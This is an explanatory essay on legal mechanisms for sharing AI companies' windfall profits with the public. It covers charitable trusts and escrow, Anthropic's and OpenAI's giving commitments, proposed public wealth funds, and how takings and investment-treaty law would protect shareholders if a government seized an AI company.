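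### Patagonia's votes and Patagonia's money

In September 2022 Yvon Chouinard, founder of the outdoor clothing company Patagonia, and his family gave away the whole company, then worth about $3 billion. According to Patagonia's *Kicking off its next 50 years*, the Patagonia Purpose Trust received all the voting shares, 2% of the total. The Holdfast Collective, an environmental nonprofit, received the other 98%, which carry no votes. Patagonia promised that every dollar it didn't reinvest would go towards protecting the planet.

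Family members and their closest advisers oversee the trust, which approves board appointments and changes to the company's charter (Fortune, 2022). A more critical Fortune article (2022) argued that the family had given away the profits and kept control. That is fair, because Holdfast owns nearly all of the company but can't vote for a dividend, so it depends on directors the trust has approved.

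Patagonia was earning about $100 million a year, and The New York Times reported in 2024 that Holdfast had still given out more than $71 million since the transfer. A clothing company can usefully reinvest only so much of its profit, but an AI company could reinvest all of it for years and pay out nothing without breaking the same promise.

Holdfast may spend money on politics, so the family got no income tax deduction for its gift, according to Fortune (2022). A gift to a private foundation would have brought a deduction, but since 1969 American law has generally barred private foundations from keeping more than 20% of a company's voting shares, counting those of the founder's family. Foundations have about five years to sell the excess. If an AI founder left a controlling stake to her own foundation, it could therefore have to sell shares before a windfall.

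### How irrevocable gifts come undone

An irrevocable gift stops the giver from taking the property back, but other people may still be able to change where it goes.

They can do so most easily if the founding documents include a power of amendment, which they usually do because nobody can foresee everything a trust will face. The Carlsberg Foundation has controlled the Danish brewer Carlsberg since the nineteenth century, and its charter once required it to own at least 51% of the brewer's shares. In 2007 the foundation lowered the minimum to 25% of the shares and 51% of the votes, so that Carlsberg could issue new shares to pay for a large acquisition. The deal may well have been good for both the foundation and the brewer, but the rule against dilution lasted only until the foundation's board wanted to change it.

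Several documents may contain such powers. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) found that before Anthropic's stock market listing, its Long-Term Benefit Trust had to consent before anyone could convert the trust's special share into ordinary shares. But loops inferred that the trust's own agreement, which was then still secret, let a large majority of shareholders dissolve the trust. The agreement is now public, and the override that Mowshowitz describes requires the founders and employees to act together.

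A trustee who may hand out a trust's property can sometimes move it to a new trust with different terms, which lawyers call decanting. In *Ferri v. Powell-Ferri*, a husband had the right to withdraw most of the money in a family trust. During his divorce, the trustees moved the money to a new trust without that right, which kept it from his wife. The highest court in Massachusetts upheld the move in 2017. Trustees of AI shares might use decanting to escape a ban on selling, so the trust deed should forbid it.

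Courts can also change a charitable trust whose purpose has become impossible or wasteful, though a windfall alone may not persuade them. Beryl Buck, who died in 1975, left oil company shares worth roughly $10 million to help the needy and support other good causes in Marin County, one of the richest counties in California. Shell bought the oil company four years later, and the gift grew to more than $250 million. The foundation managing the money asked a court to let it help poorer counties nearby, but the judge refused in 1986. A founder who expects her shares to multiply should choose a purpose broad enough for a much larger sum.

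Whoever picks the trustees may be able to change a trust's direction without amending its terms. Anthropic's trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. This keeps management out of the choice, but it also lets trustees who have drifted from the mission keep choosing people like themselves. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, notes a partial safeguard in Anthropic's filing. If someone not bound by the mission got hold of the trust's special share, the directors would still have to follow the rules on the company's public benefit purpose. But that person would then be responsible for dismissing directors who didn't.

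Finally, creditors can undo a gift if the giver couldn't pay her debts when she made it, and in American states they usually have about four years to sue. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX bought about 8% of Anthropic for $500 million before FTX collapsed in November 2022. In 2024 its bankruptcy estate sold the shares for about $1.3 billion to repay customers and other creditors. If FTX had put those shares in an irrevocable charitable trust in 2022, the estate could very probably have recovered them. Effective Ventures, a group of charities that had received cash from FTX's foundation, agreed to return about $27 million.

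A gift of new shares from the AI company itself is safer in this respect. Issuing them dilutes the other shareholders but takes nothing from the company's creditors, so the creditors have little reason to complain.

### An escrow for AI shares

A founder may want a charity to have her shares eventually but worry that it will sell them too early. She could put them in escrow, which means that a neutral party, the agent, holds them and releases them only under agreed conditions. House buyers often use escrow to keep their payment safe until the sale goes through. An escrow for AI shares might have these terms:

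| Term | AI share escrow |
|---|---|
| Property | 50 million shares, with the agent as registered holder |
| Recipient | A named charity, or a named substitute if it no longer exists |
| Release | The earliest of three events: the company's yearly profits reach 0.1% of world output; two of three named experts certify that AI can do most paid work; or 31 December 2040 arrives |
| Votes before release | The agent copies the split among other shareholders |
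| Dividends before release | The charity receives them |
| Sale of the company | The agent keeps any shares in the buyer and invests any cash in a range of AI companies |
| Return to the founder | Never |

The last term matters because, if the founder got the shares back when the conditions failed, she would gain from a finding that advanced AI hadn't arrived, and her creditors could claim her right to the shares.

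Escrow agents are mostly banks, law firms and specialist companies, and they agree only to follow clear written instructions. A bank won't decide for itself whether advanced AI has arrived. If the company and the charity disagree, the bank will usually keep the shares until a court decides, which could take years.

The contract therefore needs somebody else to certify the event. In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent panel of experts would verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had achieved AGI. The AGI term appears to have ended before the panel had anything to decide. The panel might have struggled to verify a declaration, because experts disagree about what counts as AGI and a company can refuse to show them its strongest internal models.

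Profits are easier to check. OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly agreed in 2023 to define AGI as systems able to earn about $100 billion in profits. But a company can delay its reported profits by spending more, as it could under a Windfall Clause. The fixed date is the most reliable of the three conditions, because the charity gets the shares in 2040 even if advanced AI arrives in 2033 and the company hides it.

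The agent has to last that long too. If there is a 2% chance each year that it closes or comes under the company's influence, it has about a 75% chance of avoiding both for the 14 years to the end of 2040. Splitting the shares among three agents would reduce the chance of losing all of them to about 1.5% if the agents fail independently, but they probably wouldn't in the cases that matter most, such as a collapse of the courts. Choosing an agent in Switzerland wouldn't help much either, because an American company's ledger determines who its shareholders are.

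For most founders, an outright gift to a trust that limits sales seems better than escrow. It gives the charity nearly the same protection and doesn't depend on anyone's definition of advanced AI. Escrow is more useful for voting rights that a charity should receive only once a company becomes extremely powerful.

### What Anthropic's founders and employees have given

Anthropic's recent commitments range from statements of intent to gifts that should soon be final. The table lists their value at the $83 offering price, based on the share counts and TechCrunch estimates that Canelakes reports.

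| Commitment | Value | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Founders' pledges of 80% of their shares | $112 billion | Not binding |
| Public Benefit Fund | $70 billion | In a subsidiary that Anthropic controls |
| Employees' pledged shares | $20 billion | Mostly waiting for transfer |
| Anthropic's match for employees' pledges | $46 billion | Depends on the employees' pledges |

About half of Anthropic's employees take part in the donation programme. The company adds three shares for every share that longer-serving employees pledge and one for every share from newer staff. A longer-serving employee who pledges 100 shares therefore sends 400 to charity. If Anthropic issues new shares for the match, they will dilute everyone else by about 3%.

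*Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. Some early staff appear to have moved shares into donor-advised funds already. A donor-advised fund is an account at a charity, which legally owns the money and usually follows the donor's advice about grants. Once the charity has the shares, the donor can't take them back, and a later change of control at Anthropic can't reverse the gift.

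However, the gift may not share in a windfall, because charities that run donor-advised funds usually sell donated shares quickly. After the sale, the cash earns nothing extra if Anthropic's profits rise sharply. The funds also have no yearly payout requirement, so the money may stay in them for a long time.

Anthropic's founders have promised far more, but they can still change their minds. They may have to keep some of their shares for up to a year after the listing, and they haven't decided when to give or to whom. Billionaires who sign the Giving Pledge make a similar promise, to give away at least half of their wealth during their lives or in their wills. In 2025 the Institute for Policy Studies, a left-leaning think tank, found that of 22 American signatories who had died, only eight had done so.

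The founders do have one less reason to break their promise than most billionaires, because they can keep it without losing control. *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) reports that a founder could give away 98% of his shares and still help decide how to cast the founders' 50.1% of the votes.

Some gifts leave the votes with management permanently. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) describes two irrevocable agreements that let Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, vote shares owned by two charities, so the charities can't use those shares to influence the company.

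According to Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), the company made its Public Benefit Fund a subsidiary instead of a charity so that it could switch between forms of giving, including payments to particular groups of people. That flexibility could help if AI suddenly put millions of people out of work. But new owners of Anthropic would have the same flexibility, and if Anthropic went bankrupt, its creditors could claim what the fund owned.

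### A trust for everyone alive

A true windfall might need to be shared among many more people than a charity can look after. An appendix to the Windfall Clause report sketches a "Windfall Trust" with every living person, or perhaps every adult, as an equal beneficiary. A successful AI company would pay the trust, which could hand out the money or invest it for later generations. A company earning 5% of world output would owe $970.8 billion for one year, which would give each person about $118 if the trust handed it all out.

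Because the beneficiaries of a trust can sue its trustees, this version wouldn't depend on an attorney general to enforce it. To guard against government seizure, O'Keefe and colleagues suggest setting up several trusts in different countries, cutting off payments to any that became corrupt, and creating new ones. They don't settle who would decide to cut off a trust. If the company decided, it could cut off a trust for suing it, so a court or the other trusts should probably decide.

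The trust could also use its money to buy the company or its assets. O'Keefe and colleagues think this would make the promise more attractive to companies, since investors would recover part of what they had given up. But the purchase money would come out of the public's share, and insiders could charge too much if they knew more than the trustees. A purchase would benefit the public mainly if the company was still paying out only a small part of its profits.

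The same appendix sketches an alternative, a grant-making fund run by expert managers from different countries. Several managers would have to approve each grant, and a limit on what any one country could receive would work like the daily limit on a cash machine. The fund would be easier to run than a trust with eight billion beneficiaries, but most people would have no direct claim on it.

A nonprofit, also called the Windfall Trust, is trying to develop the idea. It grew out of a project at the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety organisation, and has so far worked mainly on research and policy. No major AI company appears to have promised it part of a windfall.

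### How long foundation-owned companies last

The best evidence on whether such arrangements last comes from Denmark, where foundations have owned large companies for generations. *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2018) compared these companies with other Danish firms. It found that foundations kept their shares longer than other owners did, and that their companies borrowed less, replaced managers less often and survived longer. A widely quoted figure from this research is that about 60% of foundation-owned companies survive for 40 years, compared with about 10% of others. At a constant rate, that means 1.3% of foundation-owned companies disappear each year, compared with 5.6% of the others.

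Part of this difference probably arises because founders give foundations companies that have already succeeded. If the typical company is 20 years old when the foundation receives it, the 60% should be compared with 32% rather than 10%, because at the ordinary rate 32% of companies that reach age 20 also reach 40. Foundation ownership could still explain the remaining difference, but so could the kind of founder who chooses it.

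A company can also survive while the public's share of it shrinks. Carlsberg's foundation still controls the brewer but now owns only about 30% of its shares.

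## Giving AI shares to a public wealth fund

A public wealth fund is a pool of investments that a government owns on behalf of its citizens. It gives millions of voters a reason to protect the public's share of a company, while trusts and foundations rely on a small group of people to protect it. OpenAI, President Trump and Senator Bernie Sanders all supported some form of public ownership of AI companies in 2026, but by early December none of their plans appears to have transferred any shares to public ownership.

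### Three plans

OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (April 2026) suggests, as an early, exploratory idea, a fund that would invest in AI companies and in businesses that use AI. The fund could pay its returns directly to citizens.

The proposal left open where the fund would get its assets. According to Gardels in *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*, Sam Altman had already suggested that every large company give the fund shares worth 2.5% of its market value each year. If companies issued new shares for this, the fund would own 4.9% of each company after two years, 22% after ten and about half after 27. A later government could end the levy, but the fund would keep the shares it had already received.

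In July, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was talking with the Trump administration about giving the government shares. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government* puts the gift at 1% to 5% of the company. At the March valuation of $852 billion, 5% was worth $42.6 billion, or about $125 for each American. Altman wanted every leading American AI developer to give the same percentage, but Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026) reported that Anthropic was not taking part. Anthropic later put 5% of its shares in a fund that it controls.

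Sanders wants much more. His U.S. Senate bill, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, would take half the stock of every company with more than $200 million a year in AI revenue, including chipmakers and owners of data centres. Companies with other businesses would have to separate them from their AI business within 90 days.

| | OpenAI's April paper | Talks with the administration | Sanders's bill |
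|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the shares | Open | A gift from OpenAI, and perhaps from its rivals | A compulsory levy, paid in new shares |
| Voting rights | Open | Undecided | A public commission votes the shares and names directors |
| Who receives the returns | Citizens | Citizens, perhaps through yearly payments | Americans, through payments and public services that Congress chooses |
| Law needed | Probably an act of Congress | Probably an act of Congress | The bill itself |

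Giving AI shares to a public wealth fund probably requires a new law because the Constitution lets the government spend money only as Congress directs. Existing law lets the Treasury accept donated shares only if it sells them and uses the money to reduce the national debt. Trump ordered a plan for a national wealth fund in February 2025 (The White House, *Donald J. Trump Orders Plan for a United States Sovereign Wealth Fund*, 2025). Sixteen months later, *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* (Stan, 2026) still found no legal mechanism for giving the public AI shares.

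Sanders's bill had little chance of passing in a Republican Congress, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). It will lapse when that Congress ends in January 2027, and Sanders would then have to reintroduce it.

### Half of every class of shares

Under the bill, a company with 1,000 shares would issue another 1,000 to the fund. It would also owe the fund one more share for every share it later sold to investors or gave to staff, which would keep the public's stake at 50%. New issues would therefore dilute only the private owners. If new investors bought 10% of the company, the earlier private owners would fall from 50% to 40%, losing a fifth of their stake instead of the tenth they would lose without this rule.

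The fund would receive half of each class of shares, regardless of what a company's founding documents allow. OpenAI would have to issue more of the Class N stock that lets its Foundation appoint the board, and the Foundation couldn't veto this. The Foundation would then hold half of the Class N stock, and its ordinary stake would fall from about 22% to 11%. Anthropic would have to issue a second share like the one that lets its trust elect most of the board. The bill has no rule for settling a deadlock between the commission and the Foundation or the trust. The transfer to the American public would thus undo much of what OpenAI and Anthropic had already set aside for humanity in general.

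OpenAI's voluntary gift would have a similar but smaller effect. If OpenAI issued new shares to give the government 5%, the Foundation's stake would fall from 22% to 20.9%. At November's valuation of $1.25 trillion, that would move about $14 billion from a charity for all of humanity to a fund for Americans.

*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, estimates that paying out 5% of the fund each year would give every American more than $1,000. This would cost $350 billion a year. Because private owners would hold the other half of the shares, the companies would have to pay $700 billion in annual dividends for the fund to collect that much. AI companies that spend their profits on computing power are unlikely to pay such dividends soon.

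The commission could sell shares instead, since the bill doesn't forbid it. But selling 5% of its holdings every year would reduce the public's stake from 50% to about 30% in a decade.

### A regulator that owns shares

Supporters of a public fund hope that wide ownership would make sharing politically durable, because voters who receive a payment will punish politicians who take it away. A public stake might also reduce pressure for full nationalisation. Alex Karp, who runs the software company Palantir, has been warning other chief executives that nationalisation is coming. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* that David Sacks, formerly Trump's adviser on AI, fears public ownership would itself bring companies and government too close.

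This closeness could do the most harm in regulation. Shortly before the July report, the White House had asked OpenAI to limit the release of its GPT-5.6 model to government-approved partners, according to NBC Palm Springs' *OpenAI Reportedly in Talks to Give Trump Administration 5% Stake* (2026). A government with shares in OpenAI would lose money by making such requests. If a delay reduced the company's value by 10%, a 5% stake would lose about $6 billion at November's valuation.

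That is less than a tenth of 1% of what the federal government spends in a year. The government already takes 21% of AI companies' taxable profits, and owning 5% of what remains would raise its total claim only to about 25%. So the money alone would probably not change a regulator's decisions much. The political effect could be larger if millions of voters received payments that depended on OpenAI's success. Tech Policy Press' *OpenAI's New Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age is a Policymercial* makes a similar objection, that a fund would tie social programmes to the fortunes of the AI industry.

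The conflict is much larger in Sanders's plan, where a 10% fall in AI shares would cost the fund $700 billion. His bill tries to address this by requiring the public's directors to promote safety, workers' welfare, fair competition, the environment and the company's solvency, even at the expense of profit. Reason's *Bernie Sanders proposes AI tax to give everyone 1000 a month* (2026) objects that this contradicts the bill's purpose, since a company that acts against its financial interests may have little wealth to share. Lower profits would be a real cost, but the public might sensibly accept them in exchange for a smaller risk of disaster.

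Some investors told Axios (*OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor*) that OpenAI's offer looked like a publicity stunt or an attempt to gain favour with the administration. The timing is weak evidence for this, because the talks began more than a year before the dispute over GPT-5.6. But the gift could be good business, since giving away 5% costs the other shareholders nothing if better relations with the government raise OpenAI's value by 5.3%.

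Zuckerman, in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suspects that AI companies want protection from regulation, Chinese competition and their own difficulty in making profits. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly offers the Trump administration a five percent stake* points out that a government that owned shares might be more willing to rescue a failing company. Sanders's bill bans using the fund's money for rescues, but Congress could still pay for them with other money.

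### The Intel stake

The American government already owns part of the chipmaker Intel. In August 2025 it took a 9.9% stake for $8.9 billion, paid mostly with grants that the previous administration had awarded under the CHIPS Act, which subsidises chipmaking. The government got no board seat and agreed to vote with Intel's directors on most matters. It also received a warrant to buy another 5%, which it can use only if Intel gives up majority ownership of its chip-manufacturing business.

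In the same deal, the government gave up a profit-sharing right attached to $2.2 billion of earlier grants to Intel. OpenAI's charity made a similar but larger exchange two months later. The government's exchange has worked out very well so far. Under the grant programme's general rules, profit-sharing could have returned at most 75% of a grant. By July 2026, Intel's shares had risen nearly 400%, according to Axios, which made the government's stake worth more than $40 billion.

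Many other chip shares rose too, so the gain is weak evidence of whether the government is a good owner. The deal is more useful as evidence of whether political promises last. Intel had agreed to build factories in return for grants, and a new administration then demanded shares for the same money. A later administration could change the terms of an AI fund just as freely. Citizens also have no right to any of the gain, because the government owns the shares and nothing requires it to pay citizens a dividend.

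### Alaska's protected fund and unprotected dividend

OpenAI's proposal uses the Alaska Permanent Fund as a model. In 1976, Alaskans amended their constitution to put at least a quarter of the state's oil royalties into the fund. The legislature may invest this principal but not spend it. Changing the rule requires a two-thirds vote in both houses and approval by a majority of voters.

The fund's income has no such protection. Since 1982, the state has paid nearly every resident a yearly dividend from part of that income, under a formula set by ordinary law. Alaskans have strongly defended the dividend. In a 1999 advisory vote, more than 80% of voters opposed spending some of the fund's income on government services.

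Then oil prices collapsed and left the state with a large deficit. In 2016 Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half the money for dividends, and each resident received $1,022 instead of roughly $2,050. State senator Bill Wielechowski and two former senators sued, arguing that the formula required the state to pay the full amount.

Alaska's Supreme Court ruled unanimously against the plaintiffs in *Wielechowski v. State* (2017). The state constitution generally forbids setting revenue aside in advance for a particular purpose. The 1976 amendment made an exception for money going into the fund, but the court found that it didn't cover dividends. The legislature therefore has to approve the dividend every year, like any other spending, and the governor can veto it.

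Mike Dunleavy won the governorship in 2018 after promising to restore full dividends, but the legislature usually refused to pay them. According to the findings in Sanders's bill, the dividend was $3,284 in 2022, $1,312 in 2023, $1,702 in 2024 and $1,000 in 2025. The first dividend, in 1982, was also $1,000, but prices have more than tripled since then. The old formula would have paid well over $3,000 in 2025.

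The fund has grown to more than $89 billion, according to a summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*. Constitutional protection has kept the principal safe for 50 years, through many changes of government. The dividend has survived because it is popular, but it has still shrunk when the state needed the money.

### What a later government could change

A federal AI fund would probably be weaker than Alaska's, because an ordinary law could abolish it. Sanders's bill also doesn't guarantee the 5% payout. Congress would have to approve the money each year, as Alaska's legislature has had to do for dividends since the 2017 ruling.

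Even a strict legal ban on withdrawals may not survive a crisis. Ireland set up a pension reserve fund in 2001 and barred withdrawals before 2025. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Irish parliament changed the law, and the government directed the fund to put about €21 billion into two struggling banks. An AI fund could face similar pressure if an AI company's failure threatened the economy.

A new government could also change who votes the shares. Sanders's commission would have seven members with five-year terms, no more than four of them from one party, and the president could dismiss them only for serious failings. But the Supreme Court has been giving presidents more freedom to remove the heads of independent agencies, so this protection may not last. A president who gained control of the commission would influence half the votes in every large American AI company without nationalising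 any of them. Non-voting shares would avoid most of this danger, but the public would then depend on directors to pay dividends.

Giving shares to individual citizens would protect the money better. Axios reports that OpenAI's gift might go into Trump accounts, government-sponsored investment accounts for children. Anthropic has supported "universal pre-distributive capital accounts", with priority for people whose jobs AI threatens. Each citizen would own an asset instead of hoping for a payment, and a government that took it would normally owe compensation. But people could sell before a windfall unless the law made them wait, as it does for children with Trump accounts.

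None of these plans covers the roughly 96% of humanity who live outside the United States. If OpenAI paid out $1 trillion in a year, a fund holding 5% of its shares would give each American about $145. Sharing the same $50 billion with everyone alive would give each person about $6. Other governments can buy AI shares for their own citizens, and Norway's oil fund, which Zuckerman puts at more than $2 trillion, already invests in thousands of companies worldwide. A poor country whose workers lose their jobs to American AI has no such fund, and its people can't vote for the Congress that would decide whether to share the money with them.

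## What the law offers when a government takes over an AI company

A government can take an AI company's technology or profits without a gift of shares or a levy like Sanders's. It can seize the company, or it can leave the shares with their owners and decide what the company may sell, to whom, and who keeps the money. In the United States, the Takings Clause of the Fifth Amendment forbids the government to take private property for public use without "just compensation". This protects a charity that owns AI shares fairly well if the government takes the shares, but much less if the government only makes them less profitable.

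### Control without seizure

Longterm Wiki's *US Government Authority Over Commercial AI Infrastructure* lists the Defense Production Act of 1950 among the US government's main powers over AI companies. Presidents have used the act to make companies fill government orders before any others. The company still gets paid, so its shareholders lose only the extra that other customers would have paid. But the act also excuses a company from damages if obeying the government makes it break another contract. If an AI company had promised a charity a fixed amount of free computing power and the army needed the chips, the charity could get neither the computing power nor compensation.

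Limits on exports or releases can cost a company far more, and it usually has to bear the loss. American courts consider how much value the owner has lost, what it could reasonably have expected when it invested, and what kind of action the government took. In 2024 Congress ordered the Chinese company ByteDance to sell the video app TikTok or see it banned. *TakeTok* examines TikTok's argument that this was an unlawful taking. A federal appeals court rejected that argument because ByteDance could still sell the app. Elon Musk's xAI made a similar argument against a California law on disclosing training data. Lawfare reports that a judge refused in March 2026 to suspend the law, and that xAI appealed. The Constitutional Accountability Center (2026), a progressive legal group, favors even less protection for owners, arguing that the Takings Clause originally covered only direct appropriation.

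Taxes on profits don't normally count as takings either. Suppose an AI company earns $6 trillion in a year, 5% of world output, and Congress imposes an 80% tax on everything above 1% of world output. The tax takes $3.84 trillion. If the company pays out all its remaining profits, a charity with 10% of the shares gets $216 billion instead of $600 billion. A charity is still owed $970.8 billion under a Windfall Clause, because the amount is based on profits before tax. It's less clear whether a levy that the company must pay in shares would avoid being a taking. Ilya Somin argues in The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) that Sanders's plan would be a taking, and the Cato Institute (2026) adds that calling it a tax doesn't solve the problem.

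Governments can also get shares through deals that companies feel unable to refuse. Klaassen (2026), in *The Invisible Hand Wasn’t Meant to Be Held by the State*, counts 40 companies in which the US government now owns a stake. Techdirt's *With Intel, Trump Continues His Race To Violate Every Clause* (2025) argues that shares given up under government pressure could be a taking. A charity whose stake shrank this way would struggle to win with that argument, because the company's board would have agreed to the deal.

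### Why a contract gets less protection than a share

If the government takes property, the owner can sue it in the Court of Federal Claims, and a standing fund pays any judgment without a new vote in Congress. The president normally needs a law authorising the seizure. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman had no power to seize the country's steel mills during a labour dispute.

Someone who has only a contract with the company may get nothing. In 1917 the government ordered the Allegheny Steel Company to deliver its whole output of steel plate for the next year. Omnia, another company, had contracted to buy a large amount of that steel below the market price and expected to make about $990,000 on the deal. The Supreme Court decided in 1923 that the government had taken the steel but not the contract, so it owed Omnia nothing. If the government took an AI company's models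 and data centres, a charity with a profit-sharing promise would be in much the same position as Omnia, unless its contract counted the government's compensation to the company as profit.

The law may be moving further in this direction. The Manhattan Institute (2026) warns that a recent appeals court ruling would let the government end private contract rights without paying.

Even if a profit-sharing contract stays in force because the government took only the company's shares, it may pay nothing, since the state could run the company without making a profit.

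### The price on the day of the taking

Compensation normally equals the property's market value on the day the government takes it. Suppose a charity owns 1% of an AI company worth $500 billion, and the government takes the charity's $5 billion stake. Four years later the company is worth $50 trillion, so the stake would have been worth $500 billion. The charity is entitled to $5 billion plus interest, which at 4% a year comes to $5.85 billion, just over 1% of that amount.

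That price would be fair if investors had judged the chance of the rise correctly. If they thought it was 0.5%, that chance accounted for $2.5 billion of the stake's value. But the government might have better information. An executive order that Lichtenberg describes asks AI companies to submit advanced models for a voluntary 30-day government review before release. If officials concluded from such a review that the chance was really 20%, the stake would have been worth at least $100 billion on the day they took it for $5 billion.

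Some of the evidence the charity would need to prove this might be secret. In 2011 the Supreme Court declined to resolve a billion-dollar dispute over a cancelled stealth aircraft because a trial would have exposed military secrets. When courts set compensation, they also exclude any price increase caused by the government's own need, a rule the Supreme Court applied in 1949 to a tugboat the army had taken in wartime. If military demand doubled an AI company's value, its shareholders might not be paid for the increase.

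A quick payment reduces the loss considerably. If the charity gets its $5 billion at once and buys shares in chipmakers and other AI companies that later rise twentyfold, it ends up with $100 billion. If it has to sue for ten years, it gets the same $5 billion plus interest, but only after those shares have risen.

### Northern Rock's missing support

The valuer's assumptions can matter as much as the date. Northern Rock, a British mortgage bank, ran short of funding in 2007 and survived on state loans and guarantees, which reached £54 billion according to The Independent's *Rock shareholders lose legal challenge*. The government nationalised the bank on 22 February 2008. Parliament told the independent valuer to assume that the state had withdrawn all its support. The bank would have failed without that support, so he valued the shares at zero.

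Northern Rock's shareholders included about 150,000 small investors and two hedge funds that together held almost 20% of the shares, according to Chase Cambria. They wanted up to £1.8 billion, or about £4 a share (Manifest's *Northern Rock shareholders to fight appeal*), and pointed out that the bank's assets exceeded its debts. The Court of Appeal rejected their human rights claim in 2009 (Head of Legal's *The Northern Rock case in the Court of Appeal*). Their later appeals against the zero valuation also failed (Brick Court Chambers' *Court of Appeal upholds Northern Rock valuation*, 2013).

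The same could happen to an AI company that relied on the state. Suppose investors value its shares at $300 billion, but it has $200 billion of loans that lenders made only because the government guaranteed them. Without the guarantee, it would have to repay the loans immediately, and a forced sale of its chips and data centres would raise $150 billion. Because that wouldn't cover the loans, the shareholders would get nothing under the rules used for Northern Rock.

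Congress has less freedom than Parliament to write such assumptions into law, because American judges decide what compensation is just. The judges might still reach a similar result. In 2015 a federal judge found that the government had acted illegally when it demanded almost 80% of the insurer AIG in return for a rescue loan in 2008. He awarded the shareholders nothing, because AIG would have gone bankrupt without the loan. An appeals court later ruled that the shareholders had no right to bring the claim.

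### Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac

A government can also take a company's profits while letting shareholders keep their shares. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac are American companies that buy home loans from lenders. In September 2008 a new regulator, the Federal Housing Finance Agency, took control of both under a law Congress had passed that summer. The Treasury agreed to support them in return for preferred shares with a 10% yearly dividend. In August 2012 the agency and the Treasury replaced that dividend with one equal to the companies' entire net worth above a small reserve. In 2013 the companies paid the Treasury $130 billion, instead of the $19 billion they would have owed under the old terms. The other shareholders could no longer receive any dividends.

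Shareholders sued on several grounds. In *Collins v. Yellen* (2021), the Supreme Court held that the agency acted within its powers, so courts couldn't block the arrangement (SCOTUSblog's *Collins v. Yellen*). Other shareholders argued that the government had taken their property. The Federal Circuit, the appeals court for such claims, held that the companies lost the right to exclude the government from their net worth when the 2008 law passed. It confirmed this in August 2025, according to Orrick's *Federal appellate sides with Fannie and Freddie in shareholder suit* (2025).

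Only a contract claim succeeded. In July 2026, the D.C. Circuit upheld a judgment of $812 million, including interest, in *Fairholme Funds, Inc. v. Federal Housing Finance Agency* (2026), because the agency had broken a duty of good faith implied in the shareholders' contract with the companies. By the end of 2022, the Treasury had received $151.2 billion more than it would have under the old dividend. The judgment is about 0.5% of that amount, though private shareholders wouldn't have received all of it.

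The damages were so low because the shareholders couldn't prove which dividends they would have received. They relied instead on the fall in the value of the companies' shares on the day of the announcement, about $1.6 billion. In 2012 investors didn't expect much from either company. The government had reason to expect more, since two weeks before the announcement officials had received a report showing that the companies' latest quarterly profits exceeded the dividend. An AI company's shareholders could lose a windfall in the same way if the state claimed it shortly before investors came to expect it.

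The owners of Fannie's and Freddie's bonds did much better, because the companies paid their interest before working out what they owed the Treasury. A charity with a profit-sharing contract would also be a creditor, but it would probably do worse than the bondholders. The 2008 law let the agency cancel contracts it found burdensome, and it excluded lost profits from the damages. Since a Windfall Clause promises only future profits, a similar law for AI companies could let the government cancel it and pay almost nothing in damages.

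AI companies are in a stronger position than Fannie and Freddie, which Congress created and had long regulated. That could change if Congress gave a regulator emergency powers over AI. The D.C. Circuit noted that future buyers of Fannie and Freddie shares could no longer call such an arrangement unprecedented. Anyone who acquired AI shares after Congress passed an emergency powers law would have had a similar warning.

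### Investment treaties and the Yukos award

Foreign investors may have a second form of protection. In thousands of treaties, governments promise to compensate each other's investors for expropriation and let them take disputes to international arbitration, where private arbitrators decide instead of the state's own courts. Because these treaties protect only foreign investors, the OpenAI Foundation, an American charity with shares in an American company, could not use one against the United States.

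The treaties usually set compensation at market value immediately before the taking, but tribunals may choose a later date if the taking was unlawful. This made a large difference for the shareholders of Yukos, once Russia's largest private oil company. In 2003 Russia arrested the company's chief executive, Mikhail Khodorkovsky, a critic of the Kremlin. It then demanded more than $24 billion in taxes from Yukos and auctioned the company's main oil-producing subsidiary for $9.37 billion to an unknown firm, which the state oil company Rosneft soon bought.

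Three companies that had owned about 61% of Yukos brought a claim under the Energy Charter Treaty. In 2014 a tribunal valued their loss at about $22 billion as of the 2004 auction and $66.7 billion as of 2014. It used the higher figure because the expropriation was unlawful, then deducted 25% because Yukos's tax frauds had contributed to the loss. That left roughly $50 billion, according to the High Court's *Hulley Enterprises Limited v The Russian Federation* (2026).

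If a tribunal applied the same rule to the charity's 1% stake, a government that paid nothing could owe $500 billion, compared with $5 billion if it had promptly paid the market price. But a government that refused to pay the market price is unlikely to pay the larger award.

### Collecting from a state

Even the winner of an arbitration may not be able to collect. Under the rules of state immunity, one country's courts generally can't try another country or seize its property. A state that agrees to arbitration usually gives up its immunity from a lawsuit to enforce the award. But its embassies, warships and central bank reserves normally remain protected, so the winner has to look for commercial property to seize.

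The Yukos shareholders have won repeatedly in court. The Dutch Supreme Court dismissed Russia's last appeal there in October 2025 (AP (2025)), and London's High Court ruled for them in March 2026. By then, Russia owed them more than $65 billion, including interest. They had recovered only about $1.9 million, mostly by selling vodka trademarks, according to The Moscow Times' *British Court Allows Yukos Shareholders to Pursue Russian Assets in $65Bln Dispute* (2026).

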